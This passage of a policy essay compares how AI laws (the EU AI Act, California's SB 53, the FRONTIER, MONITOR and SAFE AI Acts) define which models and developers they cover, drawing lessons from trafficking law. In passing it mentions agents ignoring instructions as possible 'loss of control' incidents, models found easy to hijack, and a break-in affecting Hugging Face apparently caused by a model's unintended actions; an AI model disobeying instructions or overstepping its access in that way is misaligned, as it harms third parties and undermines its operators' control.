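Dropping an element from a definition lets in more trivial cases. The bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", so a developer might wonder whether to report every agent that ignores an instruction. The recommendations that California published on 18 November would also expand incident reporting, and their drafters will have to answer the same question.

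### Presumptions that a company can rebut

A presumption keeps the element in the law but makes the other side disprove it. The AI Act does this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The method works best when the company knows the relevant facts and the regulator does not.

New York City's hiring law could have included a presumption that any software that scores applicants "substantially" assists the employer's decision, unless the employer showed otherwise. An employer that gave the software a weight of 30% would then have had to keep a record of the weights and produce it. The 23 employers that told the Cornell researchers they were exempt would have had to explain why to the city.

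Presumptions are harder to justify in criminal law. The Protocol's negotiators noted that the burden of proof stays with the prosecution, so a court might reject a trafficking law that made defendants prove they had not used coercion. In AI law, a regulator still has to review the rebuttals. If the median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 is right, and providers contest the presumption for a third of them, the European Commission will have to settle about 25 technical disputes.

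### Designating a model below the threshold

The AI Act also lets the Commission put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lists what the Commission should consider:

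- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- its results on capability tests
- its reach, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users.

Suppose a company distils a frontier model into a smaller one using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 12,000 European businesses sign up for it. The model isn't presumed to have high-impact capabilities, because it used only half the compute that triggers the presumption. But it has enough business users for its reach to count as high, which would support designating it, as would strong test results. In California the same model would have no special status, because SB 53 gives nobody the power to designate it.

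Designation depends on someone noticing the model, which is less likely if a company uses it only internally. It may also not suit every kind of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Weak safeguards are not the same as advanced capabilities, so the Commission might have to designate such a model based on how widely it is used.

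Nobody can yet judge how well designation works, because the Commission's power to fine providers is only four months old.

### Who can move a threshold?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary in the Commerce Department make them.

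| | Who decides? | Can the threshold go down? | How often is a review due? | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, subject to objection | Yes | When necessary | Apparently not: the figure is still 10^25 |
| California, SB 53 | Legislature, after a recommendation | Yes | Every year | No: the first report is due in 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under secretary | No | Every two years | Not law |

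An earlier version of California's SB 53 had a stronger system, which let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly report to reduce opposition to the bill. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

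In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that California's AI bills would probably lose their updating powers unless someone championed those powers. They called updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had allowed no updates except for inflation.

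The yearly report is better than nothing, but it is a slow way to update the law. Most California statutes take effect in the January after they pass, so a recommendation made in early 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. By then, another year of efficiency gains could have made the recommended figure out of date.

The July FRONTIER Act tells the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Oddly, it allows only increases. More efficient training is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the under secretary could only leave it where it was or raise it, which would widen the gap in coverage.

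An increase would still reduce over-inclusion by freeing the developers of ordinary models from duties meant for frontier developers. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July bill, describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow", so the limit was probably meant to reassure companies.

### Outside review, and repairs that went wrong

Trafficking law has reviewers who can tell a government that its definition is too narrow. GRETA, the Council of Europe's monitoring group, questions governments, visits their countries and publishes a report on each, then repeats the process some years later. The US State Department judges governments against minimum standards that Congress set in 2000, starting with whether they prohibit severe forms of trafficking. Governments with the lowest ranking can lose some American aid.

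Outside pressure can work quickly, as when Costa Rica rewrote its definition within two months of an appeal by the Organization of American States. But a reviewer cannot force a legislature to act. In 2021, after two decades of American reports, Silver still found 31 laws narrower than Article 3, and England has kept its travel requirement since 2015 despite both kinds of review. A reviewer's own standard may also have gaps. The American standards use the American definition of trafficking, which does not mention organ removal, so a law that omits it could still meet them.

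A government can also follow advice and make its law worse, as Hungary and Ecuador did when they added the means element without exempting children.

Suppose a man recruits a fifteen-year-old Hungarian girl into prostitution by buying her gifts, without threats or lies. Before July 2020, the prosecutor had to prove only the recruitment and the purpose. After the reform, the prosecutor also had to show that the gifts counted as one of the means in the law's definition. A clause exempting cases with victims under eighteen from the means requirement would have avoided this problem and still answered GRETA's concern about cooperation with other countries in adult cases.

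Drafters can catch this kind of mistake by applying the old and new wording to the same cases before a vote. For trafficking, the cases might include a deceived adult, a child who was not coerced and a worker who was never transported. For AI, they might include a distilled model, a stolen copy of a model's weights and a laboratory with no revenue.

The July FRONTIER Act would deal only moderately well with a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, for applying only to developers with enough revenue. Under that draft, such a laboratory could train frontier models without having any duties. The post welcomes the new bill because its basic duties, including incident reports, apply to any developer that passes the compute threshold.

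But the heavier duties still depend on revenue. A "large" developer must have earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or a yearly audit. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover companies with modest AI budgets and large sales of other products.

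The July bill improves on California's timing. It recalculates each developer's revenue and spending every month, while California uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that passed the federal thresholds in March would become a large developer in April and would normally have 90 days to publish its framework.

### How do the main coverage tests compare?

Arnold and Bernardo suggest four criteria for a coverage test. It should track the risk that the law is about, be hard to circumvent, be clear to the companies it covers, and stay accurate or be easy to update as technology changes. They apply the criteria mainly to compute and compare it more briefly with capability. The table extends their approach to a test of a company's total AI spending, and takes account of what has happened since they wrote:

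| Test | Tracks risk | Resists circumvention | Clear | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair, and getting worse | Fair | Good | Poor without updates |
| Capability | Good | Poor if companies test themselves, better with outside testers | Poor | Good |
| Company's AI spending | Fair | Fair if affiliates count together | Good | Fair |

In 2025 Arnold and Bernardo gave compute a higher rating than it has in the table. They thought it correlated strongly with advanced capabilities and was hard to circumvent. They accepted that models can improve by using more compute when they answer, but argued that a model with more training compute still tends to do better than one with less if both use the same amount per answer. That may still be true of models built with the same methods, but it is a weaker argument for a fixed threshold now that several of the most capable Claude models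 have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Compute thresholds are still clearer than capability tests. A developer at 10^24 FLOP knows that it is exempt in California and one at 10^27 knows that it is not, so only developers close to the threshold need to argue over how to count. Capability tests give a much less certain answer, because a model may do well on one test of biological knowledge and badly on another. Maldonado proposes that Congress ask CAISI to write a capability-based definition with industry's help and update it regularly, which would at least give every developer the same tests.

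A spending test would cover a developer that relies on many efficient training runs but miss a small team that distills models. A fixed dollar threshold would also cover more companies as the industry grew. Arnold and Bernardo preferred a compute test to tests based on the developer, partly because the risks come from the models and developers vary widely.

They recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter and then testing the capabilities of the models above it. If the law covers only models that meet both tests, a highly capable model below the compute threshold stays exempt unless the regulator can designate it. A legislature that wanted to cover Anthropic's efficient models and a small team that distils models could apply the law to any developer that meets a low compute threshold, meets a spending test or is designated by the regulator.

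### What would the new federal bills change?

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who led the original bill with Obernolte, published a summary of a new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

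None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be only a minimum. California could lower its own threshold or designate smaller models, and a mistake in the federal definition would not leave a gap in every state. However, developers might face several definitions at once. If Trahan's new version kept the rule that thresholds can only rise, state laws would be the main way to correct a federal threshold that was too high.

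The SAFE AI Act also has a useful fallback, which according to Hashim and colleagues would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have been able to claim its losses from OpenAI without showing that anyone intended the break-in or that the incident met California's definition. But a victim could sue for damages only after the harm had occurred, and only if it could trace the attack.

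Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If efficiency improved fourfold to sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen to between an eighth and a fifteenth of its level at passage. Any fixed compute threshold that Congress added to the bill would need an update before the law was fully in force.

### Do flexible definitions cost too much predictability?

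Companies can reasonably object to this flexibility. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead, and a regulator that can move the threshold might impose new duties halfway through. A regulator might also stretch a law on mass-casualty risks to cover ordinary chatbots. Trafficking law gives that fear some support, since authorities have used broad definitions to justify raids on sex workers and migrants.

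Arnold and Bernardo sensibly reply that legislators can set a timetable for reviews, require notice and public comment, and say what evidence the regulator must consider. Legislators can also limit future changes with a purpose clause, for example one that extends the law "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some domain, or to those that substantially increase a named risk. Courts would then reject a regulator's attempt to cover recipe chatbots.

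The July FRONTIER Act already includes some of these protections. A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. With that much notice, the ban on lowering thresholds looks excessive. A law could instead let the regulator lower the compute threshold by up to a factor of ten at each review. That would keep pace with sixfold annual gains in efficiency if reviews were yearly, but not if they were every two years, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold between reviews.

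Designation is less predictable than a threshold, but it gives a company clear notice because the Commission has to name the model. Under the AI Act, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Fixed wording does not guarantee predictability either, since an employer may not know whether it is covered by the fixed definition in New York City's hiring law.

Arnold and Bernardo also worry that state agencies may lack the staff and expertise to update a definition well. They propose naming a competent agency and giving it money, data and access to outside experts. This may be the hardest of their conditions to meet. New York City's department said it waited for complaints about hiring software because its resources were limited, and deciding which AI models are dangerous is a harder job.

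Flexible laws can protect companies too. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a process for exempting models that have fallen out of use, or that have been on the market for months without adding to the risk the law targets. They would also consider lighter duties for start-ups and exemptions for open-source developers, as long as regulators could revise the open-source exemptions if the danger grew. If an agency can exempt harmless models one at a time, legislators have less reason to protect small companies by raising the threshold for everyone.
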